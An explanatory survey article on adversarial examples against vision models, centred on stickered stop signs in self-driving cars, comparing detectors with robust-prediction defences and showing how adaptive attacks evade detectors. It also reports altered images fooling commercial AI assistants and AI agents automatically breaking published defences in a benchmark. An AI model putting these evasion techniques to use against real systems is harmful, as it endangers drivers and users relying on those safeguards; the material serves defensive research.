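# Detecting adversarial examples or answering correctly under attack: defences for real-time and safety-critical systems

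## What is an adversarial example, and what can a defence do about it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The input may be an image, a sound recording, an email or a piece of software. A person would usually not notice the change, or would notice it and ignore it. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) accordingly defines an adversarial example as an altered input that changes the model's answer but not a human annotator's.

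Researchers were already fooling spam filters in 2004 by changing spam emails, according to Serban, Poll and Visser's survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020). The term "adversarial example" came about ten years later, when Szegedy and colleagues found that very small changes to an image could mislead deep neural networks, the kind of model behind most modern image recognition. Altered images still mislead commercial assistants, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, as Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues showed in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) using basic techniques more than a decade old. Their attempts to make six such models misidentify people or let banned images through succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the task. They call the robustness of these systems to altered images "largely unsolved".

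### A stop sign with stickers on it

A car can read road signs using a camera and a classifier, a model that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign to fool such a classifier. The stickers looked like graffiti, which most people expect on a sign and ignore. The classifier read the sign as Speed Limit 45 in every image they took in the lab and in 84.8% of the video frames they recorded from a moving car.

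Eykholt and colleagues used the model itself to compute the pattern. Anyone with a copy of a neural network can compute, for each pixel, which small change would raise the score of a chosen wrong class. The attacker makes that change, computes again, and repeats this many times. Because distance, angle and light keep changing on a road, Eykholt and colleagues searched for a single pattern that worked across many photographs of the sign. They also confined it to the sign's surface and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

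A visible pattern of this kind, confined to one region, is called an adversarial patch. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) showed that a patch need not belong to a particular object. They put a printed sticker on a table, and a classifier labelled the whole photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes a patch for road signs that runs along the edge of the sign, away from the digits and arrows that drivers look at first.

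Cars on sale seem to be harder to fool than research models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published attacks on four recent car models. The attacks aimed to hide a sign from the car rather than make the car mistake it for another sign. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 never worked. The other two, both against the stop sign on the same car model, worked in all three attempts. The attacks may have failed so often partly because three of the four car models kept a detected sign in memory until the car had passed it, so a hiding patch has to work throughout the approach.

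### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

No defence can work against an attacker who may change the input without limit, since that attacker could paint over a stop sign completely. Researchers therefore state a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Its main number is usually the perturbation budget ε, the largest change they assume the attacker can make. The attacker must keep d(x, x̂), the distance between the original input x and the altered input x̂, at or below ε.

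There are several ways to measure that distance. The ∞-norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The 0-norm is the number of pixels changed, by whatever amount. The 2-norm is the straight-line distance, which stays small when many pixels change a little.

A patch needs a different kind of budget, one that limits area and leaves strength free. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, write the attacked image as

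r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x′

where r is a grid with 0 inside the patch and 1 everywhere else, x′ is any image at all, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Outside the patch the original survives, and inside it the attacker has a free hand. The patch may sit anywhere. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a patch covering 2% of the area is a square about 32 pixels wide.

Much of the literature studies small changes spread over the whole image, although someone attacking a car would more likely use stickers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that the threat model of small changes is "highly limited", but argue that a model which fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too. Success against small changes doesn't show that a model will cope with stickers.

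The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. White-box attackers have full knowledge, while black-box attackers have little or none and can at most send inputs and look at the answers. Gray-box attackers fall in between. Black-box attackers can still succeed, because an adversarial example made for one model often works on another. Zhang and colleagues made their examples on public models and then tested them on commercial ones whose inner workings they did not know.

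In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows what defence is in place and designs the attack to get around it. If the car has a detector, the attacker looks for stickers that produce the wrong label without triggering the detector. Carlini and colleagues argue that every evaluation should assume such an attacker, following the principle from cryptography that a method must stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Researchers have often fallen short of this. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen of the defences they took from leading conferences, although almost all the original papers had reported adaptive tests. A figure for robust accuracy (the share of inputs that a model still answers correctly under the strongest attack tested) is therefore reliable only if that attack is strong.

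### One frame, three models

According to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), most defences train the model to answer altered inputs correctly, clean the input before the model processes it (purification), or add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. Training and purification aim at robust prediction, which is a correct answer despite the attack. A detector on its own supplies no answer. In the car, the frame with the stickers goes next to the planner, which decides when to brake and steer.

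Without a defence, the classifier outputs "Speed Limit 45". The planner receives this label with nothing to mark it as wrong, so the car may drive straight through the junction.

A detector gives the planner either a label or the symbol ⊥, which means "no answer". *PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) is a defence of this type. It covers one part after another of the features it has extracted from the image, and raises an alert if a confident answer from any partly covered version disagrees with the original answer. If it raises an alert for our frame, the planner receives neither the false speed limit nor the stop sign, so something else has to decide what the car does. Xiang and Mittal suggest that the car alert the driver and return control. Many authors call a detection-only defence like this "passive", though they do not all use the word in the same way.

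PatchCleanser, a robust prediction defence, masks parts of the image in two rounds. At least one mask hides the whole patch, and the defence uses agreement and disagreement among the model's predictions on the masked copies to choose a label. If this succeeds on a stop sign, the planner receives "stop" and brakes as it would for an unaltered sign. It needs no fallback plan, and it may receive no warning that someone has tampered with the sign. Xiang and colleagues wanted a model that doesn't abstain because an attacker can force a detector to abstain every time, which is serious in a car with no human driver to take over.

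If a detector misses the stickers, the planner gets a wrong label with no sign that it is wrong, just as it would with no defence. A robust model cannot output ⊥, so all its failures have this result.

Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated budget succeeds on a given input. They also come in two kinds. *CrossCert* (2024) distinguishes certified detection, which produces a warning, from certified recovery, which guarantees the same label for every attacked version of an image. PatchCleanser offers recovery, and on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, its proof covers 62.1% of the test images against a patch covering 2% of the image. There is no guarantee either way for the rest.

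### Risk, robust risk, and robust risk with detection

Comparing these models requires a way to count their errors. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives three definitions and uses them in a theorem relating the two tasks. In the definitions, f is the model, x is a clean input and y is its correct label. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false, and E is the average over all inputs.

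Risk = E [ 1{ f(x) ≠ y } ]

Robust risk at ε = E [ max over x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{ f(x̂) ≠ y } ]

Robust risk with detection at ε = E [ max over x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{ f(x) ≠ y or f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥} } ]

Risk is the ordinary error rate on clean inputs. Robust risk is the worst-case error rate, where an input counts as an error if any alteration within the budget makes the model answer incorrectly. For patches, the maximum is over every image the attacker can produce. The third formula is for models that can output ⊥, and it counts an altered input as safe if the model rejects it or answers it correctly.

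Rejecting a clean frame, however, counts as an error, just as misreading it does. Without this rule, a model that output ⊥ for every input would get a perfect score, even though it would never report a stop sign.

The two formulas can give very different risks for the same model. In an invented example, a model with a detector gets 100 clean frames of stop signs. It answers 92 correctly, misreads 5 and rejects 3, so its risk is 8%. An attacker then tries every allowed patch on the 92 good frames and gets a wrong label past the detector on 20 of them, which raises the robust risk with detection to 28%. The other 72 frames count as safe, even if the attacker can force ⊥ on all of them. In that case, the second formula, which treats ⊥ as a wrong answer, gives a robust risk of 100%. Which figure is relevant depends on how the car can respond to ⊥.

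### False alarms, deadlines and two kinds of attack

A detector's true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs it flags, such as frames of the sign with the stickers. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags, such as frames of a clean sign with a leaf across it. *Jujutsu* (2021), a defence against patches, had a true positive rate of 98.35% and a false positive rate of 1.55% in one set of tests.

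A detector with a false positive rate of 1.55% would produce a false alarm about every two seconds on a camera that delivers 30 frames a second. This estimate is crude, since neighbouring frames resemble each other and a real system would pool them, but it shows how a low rate per image can still mean frequent false alarms for a driver. The defender can reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more attacks. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who proposes a detector publish the full ROC curve, which shows this trade-off, rather than one favourable point on it.

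Latency is the time a system takes to produce an output. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 metres for every tenth of a second the model spends on a frame. The deadline is the latest time at which the output is still useful. For a stop sign, the output must arrive while the car can still brake before the junction. A speed limit sign has a later deadline because the limit begins to apply only at the sign, and the cars that Wang and colleagues tested displayed a new limit only as they passed it.

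An integrity attack makes outputs wrong, as when the stickers turn "stop" into "Speed Limit 45". An availability attack makes outputs late or missing, which disrupts what NIST calls "timely and reliable access" to the system. For example, a patch could trigger ⊥ in every frame until the car has passed the sign. The stickers are an integrity attack on an undefended model, but they become an availability attack if a detector catches them every time, because the planner then gets no reading of the sign. NIST also lists energy-latency attacks, which make a model use more computation and time on an input, so that even a correct answer can miss its deadline.

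## Why is flagging an input called a passive defence?

Authors who call detection passive usually mean that it blocks an attacked input without recovering the correct answer. The term has no settled definition, and authors also use "reactive", "proactive", "active", "mitigation" and "guard" to classify defences. The same kind of detector can count as reactive in one survey and proactive in another, depending on how each author classifies defences.

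### What the labels sort by

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) calls a defence "reactive" when it responds to attacks that have already happened. In the paper's example, filters learned to recognise the text of spam emails, so in 2005 spammers began putting the message inside an attached image. Filter designers responded with software that reads text in images and with signatures of known spam images, and the spammers then added random noise to the images. A proactive designer tries to anticipate attacks by simulating them before the system goes into service. The paper lists attack detection as both a reactive and a proactive defence. It is reactive when an operator spots a new kind of attack and retrains the filter on it, and proactive when the designer builds in a rule that rejects inputs far from the training data.

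Other authors use "reactive" for a defence that operates at run time, regardless of when it was built. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, call a defence reactive if it acts before the input reaches the model and leaves the model unchanged. This includes detectors and input cleaning, such as image compression. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) makes the same distinction and classes adversarial training (training on attacked examples) and certified defences as proactive. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) adds a "hybrid" class for systems that combine robust training with run-time defences.

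By 2020 Serban and colleagues had dropped the pair of terms. They argued that one could call most of the literature reactive because it responds to a known threat, namely attacks that make small changes to an input. They divide defences into guards, which stand in front of the model, and defences by design, which change its architecture, training data or training objective. Detectors and input cleaning are both guards.

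*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2020) classifies defences by their output. Input cleaning and robust training "proactively" recover the correct prediction, while detection "reactively" decides whether the model should make a prediction at all. This classification no longer groups input cleaning with detection, although input cleaning itself works the same way.

"Passive" is no better defined. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on AI systems that referee scientific papers, compares proactive defences to preventive medicine and passive ones to security checks at a door. Its passive group contains both detectors and sanitisers, which clean inputs or data. *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (2024) defines passive defence as action taken after an attack, such as making a model forget training data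 that an attacker has tampered with. It then calls one detector a "proactive measure", though that detector would probably count as passive in *When AI reviews science*. The detector compresses each input and flags it if compression changes the model's output a lot.

Two other works avoid the problem by naming what a defence does. *SoK* (2022), a survey of AI security in autonomous driving, sorts defences by goal into detection and mitigation, and counts a method that removes perturbations from images as mitigation. It found no defence that aimed to prevent attacks. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) lists robust training, detection with rejection, and purification. These categories are more useful to someone building a car than "passive" or "reactive" alone, because they indicate whether the planner will receive a label or ⊥.

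### The argument behind the label

The word "passive" is also a criticism, and different authors make different parts of it. Flagging an input does not recover the right answer, and it leaves the model as vulnerable as before. An attacker can therefore choose when to interrupt service by sending inputs that the detector will flag.

A detector, by definition, does not recover the correct answer. Liu and colleagues describe input cleaning as the search for a filter g such that f(g(x̂)) = f(x), where f is the original model, x the clean image and x̂ the attacked one. They describe robust training as the search for a new model f′ such that f′(x̂) = y, the correct label. A detector is a separate function that outputs 1 if someone has tampered with the input and 0 if not. The planner cannot determine from a 1 whether the sign means "stop" or "give way". Liu and colleagues add that the methods which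 recover the answer are usually harder to build.

Zheng (2020), in *Investigating Image Applications Based on Spatial-Frequency Transform and Deep Learning Techniques*, a project report from Télécom Paris, takes the strongest position against detection. Under the heading "Detect or Defend?", Zheng argues that a system in use also receives noisy inputs and clean inputs that the model misclassifies. Detecting attacks doesn't increase the share of these that the model gets right, so Zheng concludes that detectors are "not practically useful for maintaining the performance of classifiers". This is true if performance means the share of inputs that get a correct label, but it doesn't establish that a system needs a label for every input, which Zheng assumes.

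The claim that the model stays vulnerable is also correct for most detectors. The detector only keeps the classifier's wrong label from the planner, and an attack that gets past it reaches an undefended model. But leaving the model unchanged has an advantage. Serban and colleagues noted in 2020 that guards place no restrictions on the model they protect, whereas defences by design require retraining it. Input cleaning also leaves the model vulnerable, since it only puts a filter in front of it. This is probably why some authors call cleaning passive or reactive even though it supplies an answer.

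A detection method can also change the model. Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020), in *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*, call their approach proactive because it changes the model to mislead the attacker. They tie a hidden mark to each class and combine the classifier's scores with those of a watermark decoder, a program that measures how strongly an image carries each mark. An attacker who raises a wrong class's score also unintentionally strengthens that class's mark in the image, so the detector looks for unusually strong marks.

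They tested this defence on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using an attack called DeepFool. The attack succeeded 1.9% of the time when it ignored the detector and 3.3% when it used the detector's output. Against three earlier detectors, which it also ignored, it succeeded between 78.5% and 98.5% of the time. The defence's weak point is the join between its two parts, because an attacker who can see it can separate out the original classifier and attack that. Zhang and colleagues also describe a version that goes beyond detection by estimating the original label.

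The last criticism is that flagging gives attackers some control over when the system doesn't answer. Even if the detector never misses an attack, someone who puts stickers on stop signs can choose the junctions where the car has no reading of the sign. This is an availability attack, and attackers may trigger alarms for that purpose. A model that kept answering "stop" would not give them this control. The objection is serious when an interruption does real harm, but if the interruption is merely annoying, the attacker gains little, and certainly less than by choosing the label.

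Serban and colleagues have twice pointed out that whether a system can discard a flagged input depends on its use. In 2018 they observed that most papers on detection propose to discard the input, and they called attempts to recover and correctly classify it "an important step for safety critical applications where no input can be discarded". In 2020 they wrote that a cloud storage provider's object detector can refuse to classify an image, but an autonomous vehicle "might not be able" to, since the image may show an important traffic sign. They also noted that cleaning the input can have side effects. For instance, compressing a high-resolution medical image can make the model less accurate.

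### When a correct label is no use

In *When Not to Classify*, Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) dispute the assumption that a defender should always want the correct label. They ask where the attacked input came from and who receives the answer.

In one scenario, the attacker alters an image from their own collection and submits it. No honest user is waiting for the result, so a correct label benefits nobody except possibly the attacker. In the other scenario, the attacker intercepts an honest user's image on its way to the model and alters it. A correct label is then useful if it reaches the honest user or another intended recipient, but not if the attacker also intercepts the reply. Miller and colleagues conclude that answering correctly under attack matters only when both the sender and a recipient are honest.

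The argument for flagging inputs is strongest in access control. A well-designed biometric system rejects anyone whose face or voice looks uncertain or atypical, even if it resembles one enrolled person more than any other, because letting in an intruder is far worse than turning away an employee. Suppose an intruder wears specially printed glasses to pass as a member of staff. The system doesn't have to identify the intruder, because the door stays shut whether it identifies them correctly or rejects the input (⊥).

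Detecting an attack can also be useful in itself, because the operator can then block the attacker's access, ask a person to decide, or switch to a cautious action, such as pulling a car over. Miller and colleagues argue that nobody should base a diagnosis on a scan that an attacker has altered, so a hospital's system should check for an attack first, and staff should take a new scan if it finds one. Some attackers also send a model thousands of inputs to copy it from its answers, and refusing to answer gives them the least information.

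Some attacked images may have no correct label to recover. Miller and colleagues point to published attacks on handwritten digits that added so much visible noise, a person could no longer be sure of the digit. When a 3 has become unreadable, "don't know" is a better answer than "3".

Their own system runs a detector first and classifies the input only if the detector raises no alarm. They argue that this can serve honest users and stop attackers on the same service if the false positive rate is low enough.

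The argument is much weaker for the stop sign. Miller and colleagues count a person who alters a road sign as an interceptor, and the car is an honest recipient that needs the label. They accept that situations with an honest sender and recipient may be common. They expect situations where the attacker is the source to be common too, but they have not measured this. For the car, then, their case for detection depends on how serious the drawbacks of the cautious action are.

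### When refusing is worth the cost

A model that is allowed to refuse can make decisions with the lowest expected cost, as Miller and colleagues note, if it takes into account the costs of different errors and the cost of refusing. The simplest version of this idea is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on the machine recognition of printed characters. It tells the system to reject an input when

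probability of error × cost of error > cost of rejecting

The left side is the expected loss from answering, assuming a correct answer causes no loss. The right side is the loss from refusing, which the system incurs whether or not its answer would have been correct.

Two hypothetical systems each have a 0.02 probability of error on their current input. An error causes a loss of 1,000 in either system, so the expected loss from answering is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. All the losses here are illustrative and have no particular unit.

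| | Identity check from a photo | Car approaching a sign |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from answering | 20 | 20 |
| What rejecting means | The customer uploads the photo again | The car makes an emergency stop |
| Cost of rejecting | 1 | 50 |
| Cheaper choice | Reject | Answer |
| Reject if the probability of error exceeds | 0.001 | 0.05 |

The two systems have the same model error and the same loss from a mistake, but the identity check should reject the input and the car should accept it. The thresholds in the last row are the loss from rejecting divided by the loss from an error. The identity check should refuse whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds one in a thousand. The car should brake hard in traffic only when that chance exceeds one in twenty.

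Robust prediction is most useful when a system cannot refuse an input at a small loss, because the system must then reduce its errors to limit its losses. Suppose a better model halves the probability of error in the same example to 0.01. The car's average loss per sign falls from 20 to 10. The identity check gains nothing on this input, because it would still refuse and lose 1.

### An attacker chooses the inputs

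The calculation depends on the figure of 0.02, which an attacker can make meaningless. A designer would typically get this figure by testing the model on ordinary signs and counting two errors in every hundred, so it applies to the next sign only if that sign resembles the ones in the test. Biggio and Roli call this the stationarity assumption, meaning that training data and later inputs come from the same distribution. An attacker deliberately violates it. If a set of stickers fools the model every time, the probability of error on that sign is 1 and the expected loss from answering is 1,000, so the car should stop. A car that relies on the fixed figure still calculates a loss of 20 and drives on.

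Estimating the probability separately for each input doesn't solve the problem. The obvious estimate is the model's own confidence, with 98% confidence taken to mean a 2% chance of error. But Biggio and Roli argue that a realistic attacker will look for the change that makes the model most confident in the wrong label, within whatever limits apply, rather than the smallest change that flips the label. The printed sticker that Brown and colleagues put on a table made a classifier 99% confident that the image showed a toaster. Under Chow's rule, 99% confidence means an expected loss of 10, so a car using the losses above would trust that answer more than an ordinary one.

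A detector can help by providing separate evidence that someone has tampered with the input. How much an alarm should change the decision depends on how common attacks are. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a detector flags 98% of attacked signs and 2% of clean ones, and that the model always misreads an attacked sign. If one sign in 1,000 is attacked, then among 100,000 signs the detector flags 98 attacked ones and 1,998 clean ones. The model misreads all 98 attacked signs and about 40 of the flagged clean ones, so after an alarm it is wrong with probability about 0.066. The expected loss from answering is then 66, and the car should stop. If only one sign in 10,000 is attacked, the expected loss is about 25, and the car should ignore the alarm.

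The attacker controls that frequency as well. Attacks may be absent for years and then appear on every sign along one road, so a rate measured last year is a poor guide. An attacker who knows the detector can also look for stickers that it misses, and then the 98% no longer holds either. The formulas for robust risk deal with this by assuming the worst change within the budget for every input, instead of averaging over past inputs.

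The designer could make the rejection rule stricter by accepting only inputs close to the training data. Biggio and Roli show that this stops more attacks but also rejects more legitimate inputs. A stricter rule still cannot stop an attack that gives the altered image the same internal features as a genuine member of another class. If the features the model extracts from the stickered stop sign match those of a real speed limit sign, no rule that uses only those features can distinguish the two.

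## How do detectors work, and do they survive an attacker who knows them?

Detectors often catch most of the attacks in their designers' own tests, but researchers with full knowledge of a published detector have usually got past it. Most detectors look for one of four signs: a pattern that a second network has learned to recognise, internal features far from those of normal data, an answer that changes when the image changes slightly, or disagreement between frames, cameras or models.

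### A second network trained to spot attacks

The designer runs an attack on the training images and trains a second network to tell the altered images from the originals. This network can take as input either the image or the values inside the classifier's layers. Alternatively, the designer can add an extra class for attacked images to the classifier itself.

Such a detector may recognise only the attacks it was trained on. Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) found in *SafetyNet* that attacks missing from the training data easily fooled a detector of this kind. Their own detector reduces each value in one of the classifier's last layers to a coarse code, such as 0 or 1, and compares the resulting pattern with stored patterns. After training on one attack, it recognised others more reliably.

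A detector that reads the inner layers reuses values the classifier has already computed, so it adds only the time its own layers need.

### Distance from normal data

A classifier's last hidden layer turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and images of the same class tend to have similar ones. If the model labels an image "Speed Limit 45" but its features are unlike those of any speed limit sign in the training data, the label is suspect. One detector that Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined measures this with a density score:

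K(x) = average over s in X_t of exp( −‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ² )

Here h(x) denotes the features of image x, t is the class the model chose, X_t is the set of training images of that class, and σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution shrinks with distance. With σ = 1, a training image at distance 0.5 contributes 0.78 to the average and one at distance 3 contributes about 0.0001. The detector rejects x if the score falls below a threshold.

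Each check compares the new image with every training image of the chosen class, which requires thousands of comparisons even for a small dataset. Other statistical methods test whether a set of images contains attacks, so they cannot flag a single frame in time for a car to react.

### Comparing answers before and after a change

An image usually contains far more detail than a classifier needs, and an attacker can hide changes in the excess. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) remove some of that detail and check whether the classifier's answer changes. One "squeezer" reduces the number of colour levels per channel, for example from 256 to 32. Another replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which removes isolated odd pixels.

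The model computes class probabilities for the original image and each squeezed copy. Each copy's score is the sum of the absolute differences between its probabilities and the original's. The score runs from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 2, when the model is certain of one class for the original and a different class for the copy. The detector takes the highest score and rejects the image if that score exceeds a threshold, which Xu and colleagues set so that no more than 5% of clean training images would exceed it. For ImageNet the threshold was 1.21.

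The probabilities below are invented. The attacked image is a stop sign with small changes spread over all its pixels.

| Image | Version | Stop | Speed Limit 45 | Give way | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Original | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | |
| Clean | Fewer colours | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Clean | Smoothed | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Attacked | Original | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.02 | |
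| Attacked | Fewer colours | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Attacked | Smoothed | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 1.52 |

The clean image's highest score is 0.10, so it passes. The attacked image's highest score is 0.74 + 0.76 + 0.02 = 1.52, so the detector rejects it. Reducing the colours alone would have missed this attack, which is why the method uses several squeezers.

Xu and colleagues' detector caught 98% of successful attacks on handwritten digits and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with about 5% false positives. The rate varied a lot between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught nearly all examples from the attacks that make very small changes, but only 21% from a simple one-step attack whose changes often survived the squeezing. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector.

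Training the detector takes little computation because the designer only has to choose a threshold. Running it takes more. The best version for ImageNet used three squeezers, so the model had to process four images instead of one, though suitable hardware can process them in parallel. A related detector leaves the image unchanged and switches off random parts of the network (dropout) to see whether the answer stays the same. When Carlini and Wagner tested it, they ran the network 30 times per image.

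### Agreement between models, cameras and frames

A self-driving car often runs several vision models on the same image. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) compares the outputs of an object detection model, which draws boxes around objects, and a segmentation model, which marks each object's exact outline. Two reported objects match if they overlap enough and have the same label. If the first model reports 10 objects, the second reports 8, and 6 match, the shares that match are 0.6 and 0.75. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of these shares, about 0.67, and the system flags the image if the score is below a threshold.

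For one pair of models, clean images had an average score of 0.91, and an attack on the object detection model alone lowered it to 0.10. The best pairs had similar designs, even though a very different second model might be more likely to withstand an attack on the first. The attack disrupted both models in these pairs, and they then reported different false objects. These pairs reached an AUC of 99.9%, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one.

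The system processed 20 frames a second, or 50 milliseconds per frame, including the time to run both models. On that hardware, it would have to skip about a third of the frames from a 30-frame-per-second camera. In a car that already runs both models, the system would add only the comparison.

Other checks compare a car's views of the same scene from several angles and over time. *AD²* (2026) describes a detector for cars whose left, centre and right cameras have overlapping views. A trained network checks the images from all three cameras at two successive moments for inconsistencies. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) compares the objects found in the current frame with those in an earlier one. If objects suddenly vanish, a second stage examines the frame for a patch; otherwise, the system skips that stage to save time.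 The comparison works when a patch comes into view between the two frames, but a patch that has hidden a sign since the sign first came into range would presumably cause no sudden change.

### Why the detector becomes one more condition

To attack a model that has no detector, Carlini and Wagner let a computer minimise

‖x̂ − x‖² + c · L(x̂)

where the first term is the size of the change, L is small when the model gives the label the attacker wants, and c sets the balance between the two. If the attacker knows the detector, they add a term D that is small when the detector lets the image through:

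‖x̂ − x‖² + c · ( L(x̂) + D(x̂) )

The search then works as before, changing each pixel in whichever direction reduces the total. If the detector is a second network, D is low when that network outputs "clean". If it is a density score, D is low when the image's features resemble those of the wrong class. To beat feature squeezing, the attacker needs the squeezed copies to get the wrong label too, and to beat a consistency check, the attacker needs both models to make the same mistake.

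Each condition an attack must meet rules out some images, so the attacker may have to make a larger change. A detector gives real protection if no image within the perturbation budget meets all the conditions. But even a small colour image has thousands of values the attacker can adjust, and usually some combination fools the classifier and passes the detector.

Designers can try to make adversarial examples harder to find. In SafetyNet, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the coarse codes unchanged, so the attacker cannot tell which direction helps. Lu and colleagues tested this on a system that judges whether a photograph and its depth map show a real scene. Attackers got 9.9% of fakes through when they targeted only the classifier, and 16.3% when they also targeted the detector. The increase is modest, but that may be more because working images are hard to find than because few exist.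 Carlini and colleagues write that hidden or misleading gradients, the signals that guide the attacker's search, are the most common reason for mistaken claims of robustness.

### Ten detectors in 2017, thirteen defences in 2020

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first did not know a detector was present. The second knew the type of detector and how its designers had trained it, but did not have the trained detector or the exact training data. The third had full knowledge of the detector.

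The table shows the results for the first and third. Sizes of change are average 2-norm distances on handwritten digits unless otherwise noted. The comparable distance without a detector is 2.05. Principal components are the directions in which a set of data varies most.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows everything |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "attacked" class | Caught 98.5% | All attacks succeeded, change 2.26 |
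| Second network on the image | Caught 98% | All attacks succeeded, change 2.31 |
| Second network on inner layers (CIFAR-10) | Caught 81%, with 28% false positives | Evaded, change up from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Principal components of the image | Worked on digits, failed on CIFAR-10 | Evaded |
| Classifier restricted to the main components | No separate test | Easier to fool than an ordinary unprotected network |
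| Principal components of inner layers | Caught 62%, with 37% false positives | Had already failed |
| Statistical test on sets of images | Missed attacks in sets of 100 | Had already failed |
| Density score | Worked on digits, failed on CIFAR-10 | Evaded on digits, change 3.81 |
| Random dropout | Caught 75% on digits, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% of attacks succeeded, change 3.68 |
| Blurring | Undid 80% of low-confidence attacks | No larger change needed |

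Dropout held up best. On CIFAR-10, the attacker had to make changes about five times as large to evade it, although people still could not see them. On digits, the changes needed to evade dropout and the density score were becoming visible.

Attackers with partial knowledge of the defence did nearly as well as those with full knowledge. They trained their own copy of the defence on different data, crafted adversarial examples against the copy, and used them on the original. Against the defence that adds an extra "attacked" class, this worked 98% of the time, the same rate as against an unprotected model.

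Some detectors relied on accidental features of the dataset. The images of digits have a border that is almost always black, and ordinary attacks lightened it slightly. The detector based on principal components was effectively detecting this lightening, so an attacker could evade it by leaving the border pixels unchanged.

The first informed attack on the dropout detector failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to a poor choice of the function that the attack minimised. They replaced it with one that required many random versions of the network to give the wrong label at once, and 98% of the attacks then succeeded. A single failed informed attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector is secure.

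Feature squeezing was not among the ten. Xu and colleagues had argued that changes large enough to get past it might make the images unrecognisable. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger versions of existing attacks easily got past the combined detector with little visible distortion.

In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around thirteen more defences. The designers had mostly tested them with adaptive attacks that were too weak, much like the first attempt on dropout. Carlini and colleagues counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences of all types that later work had shown to be ineffective by 2025.

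### Can AI agents do the breaking?

Designing an adaptive attack used to take an expert. AutoAdvExBench tests whether AI agents can do it unaided. The agent receives the code of a defence and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within a fixed limit so that the defended model gets them wrong. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 tidy ones from a self-study course. It includes all types of defence, so its scores do not measure detectors separately. An attack succeeds if it cuts the model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images.

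In the first results, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real implementations. Carlini and colleagues report that by July 2025 Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of them, and the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the course exercises. Models have improved a great deal since, so these scores probably understate what current agents can do.

The agents often failed for reasons unrelated to security. In the March tests, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, mostly because the models kept calling functions missing from that version. The best agent got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the form an attack needs, computed useful gradients for 22 and completed a full attack on 11. A defence may therefore survive such an agent only because its code is awkward to work with. The attempts cost between $0.51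 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so a designer has little reason not to try one before publication.

### Recent detectors and physical attacks

Chen and colleagues attacked their own consistency check. Their first attempt fooled both models at once, but the average consistency score was only 0.34 because the models made different mistakes. They then added a term that rewarded agreement between the two models' outputs. This raised the score to 0.52, still well below the 0.91 for clean images, and the attack still left both models almost useless. The detector's AUC fell to 0.95 against the strongest version.

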